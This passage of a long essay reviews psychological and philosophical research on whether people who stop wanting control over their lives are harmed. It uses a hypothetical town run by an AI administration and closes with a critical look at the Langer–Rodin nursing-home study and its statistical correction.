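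In the Mahjong experiments, players who felt incompetent gave in to the key within six minutes, which suggests that the second stage doesn't always take long. Time may therefore matter mostly because it gives people more chances to fail and so lose confidence that trying will work. If so, some people could resist for decades as long as they won now and then, while others would give up in an afternoon.

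The curve describes effort, though, which can fall while desire stays the same. The Mahjong players who relied on the key responded as quickly to words about freedom as those who avoided it. It is also hard to separate effort from desire in studies of learned helplessness, the passivity that can follow uncontrollable harm.

### Beyond the laboratory

Most of these deprivations lasted minutes, and some hardly took anything away. The Mahjong players lost no control. They only read a false description of themselves as people who like being told what to do. That is very different from living for thirty years without a say over housing or planning.

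Van Prooijen's third study came closer to examining an ongoing loss of control. He surveyed 113 employees of a large Dutch city's government about how much autonomy they had in their work and how fairly their department made decisions. Among employees with little autonomy, those who saw the procedures as fairer identified more with their department (a coefficient of 0.48), felt that it respected them more (0.60) and were more willing to report a colleague's misconduct (0.42). Perceived fairness predicted none of these among employees with a lot of autonomy.

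Newer research is also consistent with this view. Versteegt, van Dijke and colleagues (2022), in *When employees experience low levels of job autonomy*, found that fair procedures reduced the effect of unfair outcomes on job satisfaction and emotional exhaustion, but only among employees with low job autonomy.

People with little freedom at work apparently still care how their superiors make decisions. That is evidence against a quick and complete loss of interest, but it doesn't show that they want more control than they used to. Employees who can't organize their own work may care about fair procedures simply because their department's decisions affect them more. The average autonomy rating in Van Prooijen's sample was also 5.48 out of 7, so many of the employees with "low" autonomy probably still had a fair amount. They could also try to regain control by finding another job, whereas the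 town's residents would have to move away.

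## The view that people need autonomy whether or not they want it

Even if Joan has sincerely stopped wanting control, she may be going without something she needs. A lack of vitamin C can make people ill even if they don't crave fruit. The American psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan developed self-determination theory, which treats three experiences as psychological nutrients: autonomy (acting willingly), competence (doing things effectively) and relatedness (feeling close to other people). If the theory is right, people can suffer from a lack of autonomy without wanting more of it.

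Vansteenkiste and colleagues define "need" more narrowly than everyday speech, where it often means a strong desire. They give five basic criteria. A need must be psychological, not bodily. It must be essential, so that people do well when it is satisfied and badly when it is frustrated. It must be inherent, meaning that it evolved as part of human nature and isn't taught by a culture. It must be distinct, rather than arising only when another need is frustrated. It must also be universal, so that it affects everyone's well-being regardless of their age, culture or personality, and whether or not they want it.

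These criteria exclude some candidates, such as doing good to others. People who feel they do good report higher well-being, but the feeling of harming others did not predict ill-being once researchers accounted for the three existing needs. Vansteenkiste and colleagues also suggest that a desire for power may compensate for a lack of autonomy. If so, Victor might need a life in which he feels less constrained, and his wish for a say would be a symptom of lacking autonomy.

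Four further criteria follow from the basic five. A need should affect many kinds of outcome, show up in specific experiences that people can describe, and help explain why social conditions affect well-being. It should also direct behaviour, leading people to look for what they lack. This last criterion fits awkwardly with people who lack autonomy and don't want it. In *Basic psychological need satisfaction, need frustration, and need strength across four cultures*, Chen, Vansteenkiste and colleagues (2014) offer a possible explanation, which they did not test. When a need is frustrated, people may at first want more of what they lack, but chronic frustration may lead them to devalue the need altogether.

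The theory also distinguishes an unmet need from a frustrated one. Autonomy is unmet when people do little that they would willingly choose, and frustrated when something pressures or coerces them. A frustrated need is always unmet as well. Nadia's yearly worry about her licence sounds like frustration, which researchers link mainly to problems such as depression and anxiety. A resident whom nobody pressures, but who rarely gets to do anything she cares about, has a need that is unmet but not frustrated. She might be listless without being depressed, so a survey that screened only for depression could miss her.

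### Willingness under someone else's rules

Autonomy in this theory means acting willingly, not being independent or having power. Chen and colleagues point out that people can willingly depend on others or be pushed into independence. They cite research on adolescents in Belgium, China and Greece that distinguished whether the teenager or the parents made a decision from how willingly the teenager went along with it. They report that, overall, willingness is more closely related to well-being than independent decision-making is.

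Even prisoners can have some autonomy in this sense. *Are the benefits of autonomy satisfaction and the costs of autonomy frustration* (Van Assche, van der Kaap-Deeder and colleagues, 2018) gives the examples of prisoners who willingly follow the rules or feel free to tell the staff they are annoyed. Joan has no control over planning, but her need for autonomy may still be fully met if she thinks the system's decisions are reasonable and spends her days on things she values. The theory therefore predicts harm from losing political control only if the loss makes people feel pressured or leaves them with little that they do willingly.

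Chen and colleagues' questionnaire separates the two ideas. They dropped the candidate statement "I feel like I have a real say in the things I do" because it didn't fit the other items well among Chinese students, for whom the phrase may have suggested independence. Dropping it made sense for comparing countries, but the statement was the closest one to what the town's residents have lost.

### Does wanting it change the benefit?

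If autonomy works like a nutrient, people who hardly want it should benefit from it as much as people who want it badly. Some psychologists expect the opposite. They think people learn what to need from their culture and upbringing, and so benefit mostly, or only, from getting what they have learned to value. Researchers can test the two views with an equation:

well-being = a + b(satisfaction) + c(desire) + d(satisfaction × desire)

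Here satisfaction is how much autonomy a person experiences. Satisfaction and desire are both measured as distances from their averages. The term a is the well-being of someone average on both. The term b is how much well-being rises with each extra point of satisfaction for someone with average desire, and c is how much well-being differs with each extra point of desire among people with average satisfaction. The disagreement is about d, which is how much the benefit of satisfaction changes with each extra point of desire. A person's benefit from an extra point of satisfaction is b + d × desire.

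In an invented example, a is 3.5 on a five-point scale, b is 0.5 and c is zero. Joan's desire for autonomy is two points below average and Victor's is one point above. Both then lose one point of satisfaction. If d is zero, both fall to 3.0, even though Joan cares less about autonomy. If d is 0.25, Victor falls to 2.75 and Joan stays at 3.5, because her low desire cancels the whole benefit of autonomy. A d near zero therefore supports the nutrient view, and a large positive d supports the view that people benefit from what they value.

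Chen and colleagues ran this test twice. Their first study surveyed 324 Chinese high-school students and 359 Belgian first-year psychology students (683 in total, although the abstract gives 685). The students rated statements such as "I feel my choices express my true self," then rated how important it was to them to feel that way. The researchers combined self-esteem and depressive symptoms into one measure of well-being, and students with more autonomy scored higher on it (standardized coefficient 0.36). For autonomy, d was 0.01 (p = .91), and it was close to zero for the other two needs as well.

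The second study surveyed 1,051 university students in Belgium, China, the United States and Peru. The researchers used half of them to develop the questionnaire and the other 526 to test the theory. They measured desire instead of importance, by asking how much students would like certain changes in their lives, such as a lifestyle in which others no longer pressured them. Students with more autonomy were more satisfied with their lives (0.42) and had more energy (0.19), and students whose autonomy was more frustrated had more depressive symptoms (0.26). These links held after accounting for students' satisfaction with their health and finances, and did not differ detectably between countries. The d was 0.07 for autonomy satisfaction (p = .09) and 0.01 for autonomy frustration (p = .80).

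Chen and colleagues conclude that even people who do not value or desire autonomy benefit from it.

### What those results can't rule out

A d that is not statistically significant may still be large enough to matter, because detecting an interaction usually takes many more people than detecting a simple association. In the second study, the coefficient and p-value imply a 95% range for d of roughly −0.01 to 0.15. If the true value were 0.15 and the average benefit 0.4, someone two standard deviations below average in desire would get a benefit of only about 0.1. The first study's estimate is also uncertain, because the Chinese students answered the three items on each autonomy scale inconsistently (reliabilities of .47 and .41, when researchers usually want at least .70). Chen and colleagues used a model that adjusts for this measurement error, but it can't restore the lost precision.

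The data also include few people like Joan. On a scale from 1 to 5, the Belgian students in the first study rated the importance of autonomy at 4.54 on average, and the Chinese students rated it at 4.38. Even most of the students with "low" scores probably thought autonomy was fairly important, so applying the equation to people who don't care about it is mostly extrapolation.

The second study has a different problem. It measured desire for a change, and students who already lived without much pressure had little reason to want one. Students with more autonomy reported less desire for it (a correlation of −.34), and those whose autonomy was frustrated reported more (.41). This fits Sheldon and Gunz's finding that people want autonomy more when they are short of it. But many of the students with low desire may therefore have had enough autonomy already, whereas Joan's desire is supposed to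 have faded because she went without control for decades.

Both studies also relied on young people's reports about themselves at a single time. A cheerful student may rate both her choices and her life more favourably, and happier students may find it easier to arrange their lives as they like. Neither study selected people who had stopped wanting autonomy after long deprivation, which is the case relevant to the town.

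### Evidence that wanting matters

Van Assche and colleagues repeated the test with 224 young adults in South Africa and found some signs that desire matters. They tested 16 interactions, pairing the satisfaction or frustration of autonomy with either desire for it or the importance people gave it, for each of four measures of well-being and ill-being. Five were significant, when chance alone would produce about one. In all five, autonomy mattered more for the well-being of people who wanted or valued it more.

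The link between autonomy satisfaction and self-acceptance, for example, was stronger in people who wanted autonomy more. The coefficient was 0.89 among people two standard deviations above average in desire for autonomy, 0.69 at one above, and 0.29 at one below. At two below, it was 0.10 and no longer significant. Taken at face value, this is close to what the rival view predicts, since the people who least wanted autonomy got no detectable benefit from it.

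But few people have desires that low, so the estimate for them is imprecise. Its margin of error runs from about −0.17 to 0.37 (calculated from the published statistics), so a moderate benefit is possible. And the measure of desire asks about a change, so some of these people may have already had all the autonomy they wanted. The importance ratings avoid this problem, but two standard deviations below their average is still 3.2 out of 5, above the midpoint of the scale. The interactions also disappeared when the researchers put autonomy satisfaction and frustration into the same equation.

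Their second study involved 156 prisoners in Belgium, and only two of 16 interactions were significant. In one, prisoners with more autonomy were less anxious, but only if they strongly desired it. The other involved unconscious desire, measured with a reaction-time test, and showed the opposite pattern, with frustration linked to aggression only among prisoners with low scores. The prisoners' conscious desire averaged 4.56 out of 5, so there were again few people with low desire to compare, and the sample was somewhat too small to detect interactions reliably.

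The rival view has more support when researchers infer people's motives indirectly. In research that Van Assche and colleagues summarize, Julia Schüler and colleagues had people write stories about ambiguous pictures, then coded the stories for signs of a need for autonomy. Among physically inactive people, more autonomy was linked to greater well-being in sport only for those whose stories showed a strong or average need. The researchers found no such difference when they used a questionnaire about how people generally make decisions.

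These picture-based effects have appeared for particular activities, such as sport or studying, but not for well-being in general. So people's motives may affect how much they enjoy choosing their exercises without affecting how much they need autonomy in their lives as a whole. Chen and colleagues also object that picture tests measure people's capacity to enjoy something, not how much they say they want it. This objection is reasonable, but the same distinction applies to Joan. If thirty years without control had reduced her capacity to enjoy autonomy, a questionnaire about what she wants might not detect it.

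Defenders of self-determination theory disagree about how much variation it allows. On a strict reading, everyone benefits equally from autonomy, but the South African results count against this. Van Assche and colleagues favour a more moderate reading, in which everyone benefits but some people benefit more than others. They concede that the rival view may be right about people with very little desire for autonomy. This concession matters a great deal for the town, because a population that had lost interest in control would contain many more such people than a sample of students does.

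### Looking for people who thrive without it

Ding and Kuvaas argue in *Exploring the Necessary Roles of Basic Psychological Needs at Work* (2025) that ordinary regression can't show that anything is necessary. Regression allows a good salary or kind colleagues to make up for a lack of autonomy, but if people need autonomy as they need a nutrient, nothing else can make up for its absence. The study instead used necessary condition analysis, which checks whether anyone has high well-being with very little autonomy. If autonomy is necessary, a graph of the two should have an empty corner where those people would be.

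They tested this on 550 employees in Germany and 417 in Britain and the United States, and the results generally supported the theory. *Are self-determination theory's basic psychological needs necessary for employee well-being?* (2025), a conference paper, reports similar results for 376 American, 373 British and 345 Chinese employees. In the British study, power and status were generally not necessary for well-being. This fits the distinction between autonomy and control, and suggests that employees can do well without being in charge.

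Necessary condition analysis suits Joan's case better than the interaction test does, because it directly tests whether people can do well without autonomy. But a strong correlation between two measures can also leave almost no such people in the data, even if neither is strictly necessary for the other. Ding and Kuvaas found the tightest limits for vigour at work and for intrinsic motivation (doing work because one enjoys it). Someone who feels forced to work probably can't enjoy it for its own sake, so part of this result may follow from the definitions. The employees had also not gone decades without a say.

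### After a long time without it

Low autonomy may also affect how much people want autonomy and how much they value it differently. In the South African study, people with less autonomy rated it as less important (a correlation of .28 between having and valuing it), and Chen and colleagues found a similar link in Belgium and China. Yet people whose autonomy was frustrated said more strongly that they wanted their lives to change. Importance and desire were almost unrelated (.04), so someone can apparently want relief from pressure without valuing autonomy much, and the reverse. These correlations can't show which came first, but they are compatible with both of the earlier views. Frustration may make people want a way out, while people who lack autonomy may gradually come to value it less.

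Van Assche and colleagues discuss the hypothesis that people who grow up in conditions that frustrate their needs may become less sensitive to the benefits of autonomy and more sensitive to the harms of frustration. The evidence so far mostly concerns the benefits. In one study they cite, adolescents whose parents had become more supportive of their autonomy over six years benefited more from a new supportive conversation with them.

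If the hypothesis is right, the town's 28-year-old might get less enjoyment from a new chance to choose than someone who grew up making choices would, at least at first. Town officials could offer her a seat on the planning committee, see no improvement in her mood after a month, and wrongly conclude that she had never needed autonomy.

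## The view that adapting to less control is harmless, and its critics

Joan may have all the autonomy that self-determination theory says she needs, even without control over planning. If so, one could conclude that losing the desire for control did her no harm.

### Why it might be harmless

Two common theories of well-being lead to this conclusion. According to hedonism, a life goes better the more pleasure and the less suffering it contains. Joan enjoys her life as much as she did when the town had a council, so by this standard she is no worse off. According to preference theories, a life goes better the more a person gets what they prefer. *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)* explains that a preference is satisfied in this sense if the thing preferred is actually the case, even if the person doesn't know about it or feel anything. Joan prefers that the system handle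 planning, and it does.

On both theories, there is still plenty wrong in the town. Victor wants a workshop and a say in decisions but has neither, and Nadia dreads her licence renewal. The claim is only that losing control doesn't harm people who have sincerely stopped minding it.

Adapting to one's options is also an ordinary part of a sensible life. A teenager who is too short for professional basketball may come to love coaching, and nobody thinks he has deceived himself. The philosopher Donald Bruckner defended adaptive preferences in 2009 partly for this reason. He argued that many preferences dismissed as sour grapes are rational and worth pursuing, and that we can identify them by asking how the person judges the preference on reflection.

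People who disagree have to tell Joan that she is wrong about her own life, which sounds paternalistic. Critics have made the same complaint about Western feminists who treat poor women in other countries as dupes of their cultures, and about people who discount what disabled people say about their lives. In both cases, people who already struggle to be heard are dismissed on a subject they know better than anyone.

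The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes has argued against explaining away disabled people's preferences as adaptive. On her "mere-difference" view, a disability makes someone different but doesn't by itself make them worse off. A critic who dismisses a disabled person's contentment because disability is bad has assumed the point in dispute. Similarly, the objection that people are content without a say just because they're used to it will persuade only those who already think such a life is worse.

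But it doesn't follow that taking control away from people is acceptable. Barnes (2009) says that her account of disability does not imply that people may cause it. Guy Kahane and Julian Savulescu objected that her defence of the view fails to explain why causing disability is wrong. In *Reply to Guy Kahane and Julian Savulescu*, Barnes says that they misread both her argument and the view. Whoever is right about disability, a person can believe Joan when she says her life is good and still think nobody had the right to abolish her council. Joan's case should also make people more suspicious than disability does, because the administration that took away her control could give it back, and has an easier time if she doesn't want it.

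Even preference theories may not imply that Joan is unharmed. *Is Utilitarianism Bad for Women?* (2017) defends these theories by arguing that people who are reconciled to their lot may still prefer better conditions, even if they don't actively desire or pursue them. Joan doesn't long for a say, and she would turn down a seat on a committee, but that may be because it would take up her evenings. If she would rather have the power to vote officials out than not have it, she has an unsatisfied preference.

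She once wanted a say, and may have wanted to keep it for the rest of her life. That doesn't matter under a preference theory that counts only her current wishes, but if the theory counts her earlier wishes, she may have lost a great deal. Saying that her preferences are satisfied therefore doesn't settle whether she was harmed unless we specify which preferences count.

### How the desire went away

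Elster objects to using people's wants as the measure of justice when their options have shaped those wants. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), he notes that a utilitarian would see no loss of welfare in keeping the fox from grapes it thinks are sour, even though it thinks so only because it can't have them. Elster adds that if preferences adapted without limit, any policy would satisfy them, so a government couldn't use the theory to decide what to do. The town could satisfy its residents by giving them a say, or by waiting until they stopped wanting one. A defender of preference theories can reply that people don't adapt without limit, and that waiting would mean years of frustration. That reply is fair, but it implies that the frustration is the only thing wrong with waiting.

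Elster doesn't condemn every adjustment to circumstances. Someone may know that her options are limited and deliberately shape her wants to fit them, as Stoics and Buddhists recommend. He calls this character planning and contrasts it with the fox's change, which happens without the fox noticing. Joan may have decided in the second year to stop letting planning decisions upset her. Or she may have rationalized her exclusion, as people seemed to do with restrictions they couldn't escape.

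It is hard to say exactly what separates the two. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, rejects three ways of doing so that he finds in Elster's work:

- The fox's change has causes, but so does character planning.
- The fox's change is unconscious, but so is the way people come to want food or sleep, and there is nothing wrong with that.
- In character planning, people's preferences about what to want shape their other preferences. But those higher preferences may themselves be the product of adaptation.

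To support the last point, Colburn uses the philosopher Marilyn Friedman's example of a woman raised to obey her husband. She doesn't want to wash the dishes, but she wants to be a wife who has no such rebellious desires. If the second desire overrides the first, she doesn't seem to have become more self-directed. Joan might similarly want to be a neighbour who never makes a fuss, and might have learned to want that only because making a fuss never worked.

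Colburn's own solution uses "autonomy" in a different sense from the psychologists. He means deciding for oneself what is valuable and living by that decision, which he also calls self-authorship. An influence on someone's values undermines their autonomy if it is covert, meaning that it explains what they value only as long as they don't know about it. For example, a cinema might flash single frames of ice-cream adverts during a film, so that the audience come out wanting ice cream and think this is because ice cream is nice. If they learned about the adverts, they might find their own reasons for wanting it or reject the desire, but the adverts alone would no longer explain a sincere preference. Likewise, the fox can't go on thinking the grapes are sour once he knows that he thinks so only because they are out of reach.

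Joan's desire could have faded in at least three ways. She may have told herself that committees are incompetent without realizing that she believed this because she couldn't have one, which is a covert influence. She may have let go of planning on purpose, which is character planning. Or her interest may have faded because nobody asked her opinion for thirty years. She wouldn't have noticed this last change, so it seems objectionable if the problem is that her preferences changed without her knowledge. But she could accept this explanation and still have no interest in planning. The influence was therefore hidden but not covert, and it isn't objectionable under Colburn's test. This may be a common way for the desire to fade over decades, in which case the test would give less reason to criticize the town than one might expect.

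Bruckner (2011), in *Colburn on Covert Influences*, argues that even where covert influence exists, Colburn hasn't shown that anything is wrong with the preferences it produces. A preference's original cause may differ from what sustains it, and neither has to be the reason that justifies it. Bruckner would have people reflect on both the preference and how they came to have it. If Joan learned that she began to look down on committees because she couldn't have one, thought it over and still preferred the system, he would see nothing wrong with her preference. Colburn could largely agree, since Joan would then have other reasons for it. They disagree mostly about people who never find out how their preferences formed, which probably includes nearly everyone in the town.

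*Authenticity and the Third-Person Perspective*, a later chapter by Colburn (2015), extends the test to well-being. He proposes that satisfying a preference makes someone's life go better only if the preference has no covert explanation. If Joan looks down on committees for a covert reason, then getting her way does her no good, however pleased she is. A hedonist has little reason to accept this. Colburn concedes in his earlier paper that people who don't value self-authorship won't be persuaded, but says they must then explain why adaptive preferences are a problem at all, which someone who thinks they aren't a problem doesn't need to do.

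### Contentment as evidence

Breakey's *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight* surveys the debate and describes a different objection from the economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum. They think deprived people's contentment is poor evidence of how well their lives are going, because people who have had little for a long time may learn to want little and to enjoy small mercies. If a government measures only satisfaction, it will underestimate their deprivation.

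Sen and Nussbaum would instead ask what people are able to do and be, which they call capabilities. Nussbaum's list of central capabilities includes being able to take part in political choices. Joan, Victor and Nadia all lack this capability, however they feel about it. In *Adaptive preferences and women's options* (2001), Nussbaum admits that her list goes against many preferences that women have had about their own lives. She answers the charge of paternalism by arguing that a government should secure the capability and leave people free not to use it, so Joan would get a vote but wouldn't have to cast it.

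The reply "you needn't use it" works better for some kinds of control than for others. A right to choose one's own doctor has little effect on someone who doesn't use it. But if an elected council took over planning, Joan would live under the council's decisions whether or not she voted, and they might be slower and worse than the system's. She can't keep the system for herself while Victor gets a council. The reply is therefore incomplete for political control, because restoring it imposes a change on people who don't want it.

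The objection is also weaker if it concerns only Joan's well-being, because showing that her contentment is poor evidence doesn't show that her life is going badly. *Disability, rationality, and justice* avoids this problem by distinguishing preferences that are a poor guide to a person's well-being from those that are a poor guide to what the person is owed as a matter of justice. Only the first kind is irrational. The town may owe Joan a say even if she is right that having one would add nothing to her life. Similarly, an employee who is happy to work for half the usual wage isn't necessarily mistaken about her happiness, but her employer can't use it to show that the wage is fair.

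Khader (2011), in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*, is less interested in how a preference arose than in what it does to a person's life. She counts a preference as adaptive, in the sense that warrants concern, if it meets three conditions:

1. It is inconsistent with basic flourishing.
2. It formed under conditions that don't help people flourish.
3. The person might change it after thinking critically about it and living under better conditions.

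Khader deliberately leaves "flourishing" vague so that its meaning can be worked out with the people concerned. She also denies that such preferences are irrational or show a lack of autonomy, so a government can try to change the conditions without implying that anyone has been fooled.

Joan might not meet the first condition. She has a home, an income and friends, and on a minimal account of flourishing that may be enough. If people need a say to flourish, the third condition matters, and the town could test it by giving her real influence for a year and then asking her again. This is a much better test than offering a council seat to someone who hardly remembers what a council did. But the year might create a new desire for influence rather than restore an old one, so a change of mind wouldn't prove that she had been missing something all along.

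Khader describes three mistakes that outsiders make, and they fit the town well. The first is to treat a choice as a person's real preference when the person is making the best of a bad situation. An official would make this mistake by concluding that Victor doesn't want a workshop. The second is to overlook trade-offs that people are forced to make. Khader's example is a woman who risks HIV infection because she could lose her income and physical safety if she angered her husband. Nadia's trade-off is far less dangerous, but she too gives something up, since she stops complaining to protect her café. The third is to confuse a different way of life with a deprived one, and Joan would say her critics are doing this.

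### The prisoner who comes to like prison

Suppose that Joan is well off and that nothing is wrong with her preference. She might still be unfree. The philosopher Philip Pettit makes an argument about this in "The Instability of Freedom as Noninterference" (2011), and its first half comes from Isaiah Berlin, the philosopher he is criticizing. It runs as follows:

1. Suppose people are free as long as nobody stops them from doing what they prefer.
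2. A prisoner who wants to leave is then unfree, because the door is locked.
3. If he comes to prefer staying, nobody is stopping him from doing what he prefers, so he becomes free.
4. But the door is still locked, and he can't have freed himself just by changing his mind. To be free, he must have the other options open too, including those he doesn't want. Berlin accepts this.
5. Now suppose the warden can lock or unlock the door as he pleases, and the prisoner flatters him until he leaves it open. Every option is open, so on Berlin's view the prisoner is free.
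6. But he has to keep the warden happy, who could lock the door again tomorrow. Pettit thinks it is just as absurd that someone could free himself by flattery as that he could do so by changing his mind.
7. So freedom requires that nobody has the power to close the door at will.

Pettit calls this freedom non-domination. One agent dominates another to the extent that it can interfere in the other's choices in ways the other does not control. A slave with a kind master is dominated even if the master never gives an order. A government that interferes with people does not necessarily dominate them if they share control over it on equal terms.

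Joan is like the prisoner who comes to like prison, and Nadia, who ticks "very satisfied" every year, is like the prisoner who flatters the warden. Pettit would say neither has become free. Joan's contentment can't remove the wrong, because the wrong is how much power the administration has over her, which her feelings don't change.

The second half of the argument is more doubtful than the first. The prisoner who changes his mind still can't leave, but the one who flatters the warden can. So one can agree with Berlin about the first prisoner and still think the second has gained some freedom, however insecure. Goldwater also denies that the concept of domination is necessary. He argues that when people supposedly lose freedom without interference, there is interference, but it extends further than it first appears. Someone applying this argument to Nadia might say that the licence rules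 already stop her from running a café without permission, so we don't need to consider what the system could do next.

It is also unclear who dominates the town's residents. Only an agent can have a power to interfere, so if the software isn't an agent, the residents would have to be dominated by whoever can change its instructions. If nobody can change them, the system may be a hardship like a bad climate rather than a form of domination. That would be odd, because the residents would have even less control than under officials who could change the software.

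Showing that people who adapt to less control are still unfree does not show that they are worse off. A hedonist can agree that the contented prisoner is unfree but deny that he is badly off. Pettit's readers will think that Joan has lost something important only if they care about freedom for its own sake, or about being someone whom others can't push around.

### Where the verdicts differ

| | Joan | Victor | Nadia |
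|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | No loss | A loss if giving up makes him unhappy | A loss, at least around renewal time |
| Preference theory | No loss, unless she would still rather have a say or her old wishes count | A loss | A loss |
| Elster | Depends on whether she changed deliberately | Still wants a say, so nothing has adapted | Still wants a say, so nothing has adapted |
| Colburn | Depends on whether the cause had to stay hidden | The same | The same |
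| Bruckner | Fine if she would endorse her preference after learning how it formed | The same | The same |
| Nussbaum | Lacks a central capability | Lacks it | Lacks it |
| Khader | Probably fine, unless flourishing requires a say | Making the best of bad options | Forced into a trade-off |
| Berlin | Unfree wherever the system closes an option, wanted or not | Unfree to open a workshop | Free to complain if her fear of a penalty is mistaken |
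| Pettit | Dominated | Dominated | Dominated |

Something is wrong with Victor's situation under every approach, though Elster, Colburn and Bruckner would have to look beyond adaptive preferences to find it. The approaches differ most on Joan. Some tests depend on how she came to feel as she does, while others depend only on what power she has.

### Harm to other people

Joan's change of heart could harm others even if she loses nothing herself.

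Victor can't restore an elected council alone, and the fewer residents who want one, the worse his chances. Officials could also point to Joan's sincere contentment as proof that the arrangement works. Khader finds it hard to justify changing preferences when people don't actually prefer to flourish. A review of her book in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* suggests asking how such preferences harm others by reinforcing oppression. Joan could answer that she has no duty to campaign for something she doesn't want. That may be true, and she may not be to blame, but Victor is still worse off because people like her stopped asking for a council.

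Later generations may lose more. The town's 28-year-old never learned how a council works, and her children won't meet anyone who served on one. If they come to want a say, they will first have to learn how to govern. They may also have more reason to want one. Joan is content with the system as it runs now, but people who live under what it becomes may not be. Most generations can change the institutions they inherit. People under an AI-run administration cannot readily do so, and it becomes harder still if nobody remembers why they would want to.

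People who ask for power also help to expose mistakes. Suppose the administration has a 1% chance each year of adopting a seriously harmful rule. If residents protest and get each such rule repealed within a year, they will live under one for an average of 0.3 years out of thirty. If nobody protests and the first such rule stays in force, the average is about 4.2 years, even though the administration is no more likely to make the mistake.

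The example exaggerates the difference, since the administration could find some errors through audits, and Joan might still report a blocked drain. People can complain about results without wanting power. But an audit compares results with the system's goals, so it may find no problem if the goals are wrong. Suppose the system keeps approving large housing blocks because it gives little weight to whether neighbours know one another. Residents could report that their street has become lonely, and the system might record every report accurately and still approve more blocks. To change the system's goals, someone has to want a say in them and have the power to get one.

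This should worry even someone who cares only about pleasure or satisfied preferences, because uncorrected mistakes harm people's welfare. They will harm Joan's too if the next bad rule concerns her payments.

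## What nursing-home experiments show about restored control

Nursing-home residents usually can't leave, and the staff may decide when they get up, what they eat and who shares their room. In the 1970s, American psychologists gave some residents a few of these decisions back to see whether they would still respond after living without them.

### A plant and a film night

Ellen Langer and Judith Rodin ran the best-known of these experiments at a nursing home in Hamden, Connecticut. In *The effects of choice and enhanced personal responsibility for the aged* (1976), they suggested that many nursing-home residents are in poor condition partly because they live in a "virtually decision-free environment," and that some of the damage might be reversible.

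The experiment covered 91 residents on two floors, excluding people who were bedridden or couldn't communicate. According to the World Database of Happiness' *Study Langer & Rodin (1976)*, the researchers chose floors with similar residents and randomly assigned each floor a treatment. The home's administrator then held a meeting on each floor, telling the 47 residents on the fourth floor that they were responsible for themselves and the 44 on the second floor that the staff were responsible for them.

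*Flipping Patients and Frames* reports that fourth-floor residents could also decide how to arrange their furniture. Harvard Magazine's *Mindfulness* (2010) adds that they could choose where to meet guests and what activities to do. The home showed a film on Thursday and again on Friday, and they could go either night or not at all. Each also had a plant to look after, while nurses watered the second-floor residents' plants.

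Residents rated themselves, and nurses rated them, before the talks and again three weeks after. Residents on the fourth floor improved more in alertness, activity and general well-being. The nurses didn't know which treatment a resident had received, according to McKelvie (2014), a psychologist who checked the original papers for serious errors and found none.

The effect on happiness was modest. On the database's scale from 0 to 10, average happiness rose from 6.31 to 6.65 on the fourth floor and fell from 5.99 to 5.84 on the second. These changes differed by only about half a point, though the difference was statistically significant, and residents on the fourth floor were already a third of a point happier on average before the talks. The figures cover only 45 residents, about half of the total.

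Nearly a third of that half-point difference came from second-floor residents becoming less happy. The administrator had just told them that the staff would take care of them, so the experiment may partly show the harm of telling people this. It also can't show which part of the fourth-floor treatment helped, because residents there got a talk, some choices and a plant all at once, and watering a plant gives someone a task as well as control.

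### Seven deaths and thirteen

Rodin and Langer (1977) followed up after 18 months. Nurses still rated the fourth-floor residents more favourably, and fewer of those residents had died: 7 of 47 (15%), compared with 13 of 44 (30%) on the second floor. The paper reported a z-score of 3.14 for this difference, which would mean that a gap that large would occur by chance about twice in a thousand times.

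That z-score was wrong, and Rodin and Langer published a correction in 1978. Christopher Green of York University reported in an email exchange with McKelvie and other psychology teachers that the corrected value was 1.74, with a p-value of .08, though another critic gives the value as 1.73. In the correction, Rodin and Langer call the result "only marginally significant" and recommend a more cautious interpretation.

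The counts are enough to check this. If the treatment made no difference, the best estimate of the death rate on both floors is 20 in 91, or 22%. The z-score is the gap between the two observed rates divided by its standard error:

z = (0.295 − 0.149) / √(0.22 × 0.78 × (1/47 + 1/44)) ≈ 1.69

This gives a two-sided p-value of .09, which differs slightly from the corrected figure because Rodin and Langer transformed the proportions before comparing them. The 95% range for the effect runs from about 2 percentage points more deaths on the fourth floor to about 32 points fewer. With one fewer death on that floor, p would have been just under .05, and with one more, about .16.

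Even this calculation overstates the evidence, because it treats the 91 residents as if the researchers had assigned each one separately. People on the same floor share nurses, infections and air, so their outcomes are somewhat correlated. If ρ is the correlation between residents of the same floor and m is the number of residents per floor, sharing a floor multiplies the variance of the gap by about 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With 45 residents per floor and a correlation of only 0.02, the multiplier is about 1.9. The z-score then falls to 1.2 and p rises to .22. Nobody knows the true correlation, and it can't be estimated from a study with only one floor per treatment.

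Hall's *Hotels and houseplants* lists ways the floors might have differed from the start. One might have had more sun or better staff, or fitter people might have lived higher up because they could manage the stairs. That last difference would have favoured the treated residents, who lived two storeys above the others. Choosing floors with similar residents makes a large difference less likely but can't rule out a small one.

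Hall concludes that there was no true effect on deaths, which goes further than the data allow, because the study was too small to distinguish a halved death rate from no effect. The psychologist James Coyne wrote in 2014 that any effect was probably spurious and had disappeared in the correction. He is right that the study gives no good reason to believe that choice prolongs life. He also concedes that much research from the 1970s, including his own, was no more rigorous.

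McKelvie still considers the design and the other analyses respectable. He points out that deaths were a small part of the results, and that they surprised Rodin and Langer, who admitted they didn't know everything about the patients. The deaths also don't explain the nurses' later ratings. If the second floor lost more of its sickest residents, its survivors should have looked healthier, which would have made the fourth floor's advantage smaller. But the ratings come from the same two floors, so any lasting difference between the floors would affect the ratings too.

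Coyne also suggests that people with plants or pets may do better because their habits change, according to the trade publication McKnight's. Someone who has to fill a watering can, carry it and bend down gets a little exercise every day. If the exercise caused the benefit, a resident would have benefited just as much from watering a plant on a nurse's orders.

The correction has had little influence. By Coyne's count in 2014, other scholarly works had cited the plant study 848 times and the correction six times. According to a magazine profile of Langer, reposted by Madan, twice as many residents were still alive in the group with choices. The real figures were 85% and 70%, so the other group's death rate was twice as high. As recently as August 2026, *The distinctiveness of human aging II* credited Langer and Rodin with demonstrating the health benefits of giving residents more discretion.

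### Visits on request

People who decide when something happens also know when it will happen, so the benefit may come from knowing rather than deciding. Richard Schulz, who later developed the life-span theory of control with Heckhausen, tried to separate the two in an experiment reported in 1976. He randomly assigned forty residents of a retirement home, individually, to four groups of ten. The first group decided when students visited and for how long. The second had no say but knew the times and lengths of the visits in advance. The third got visits at random times, and the fourth got none.

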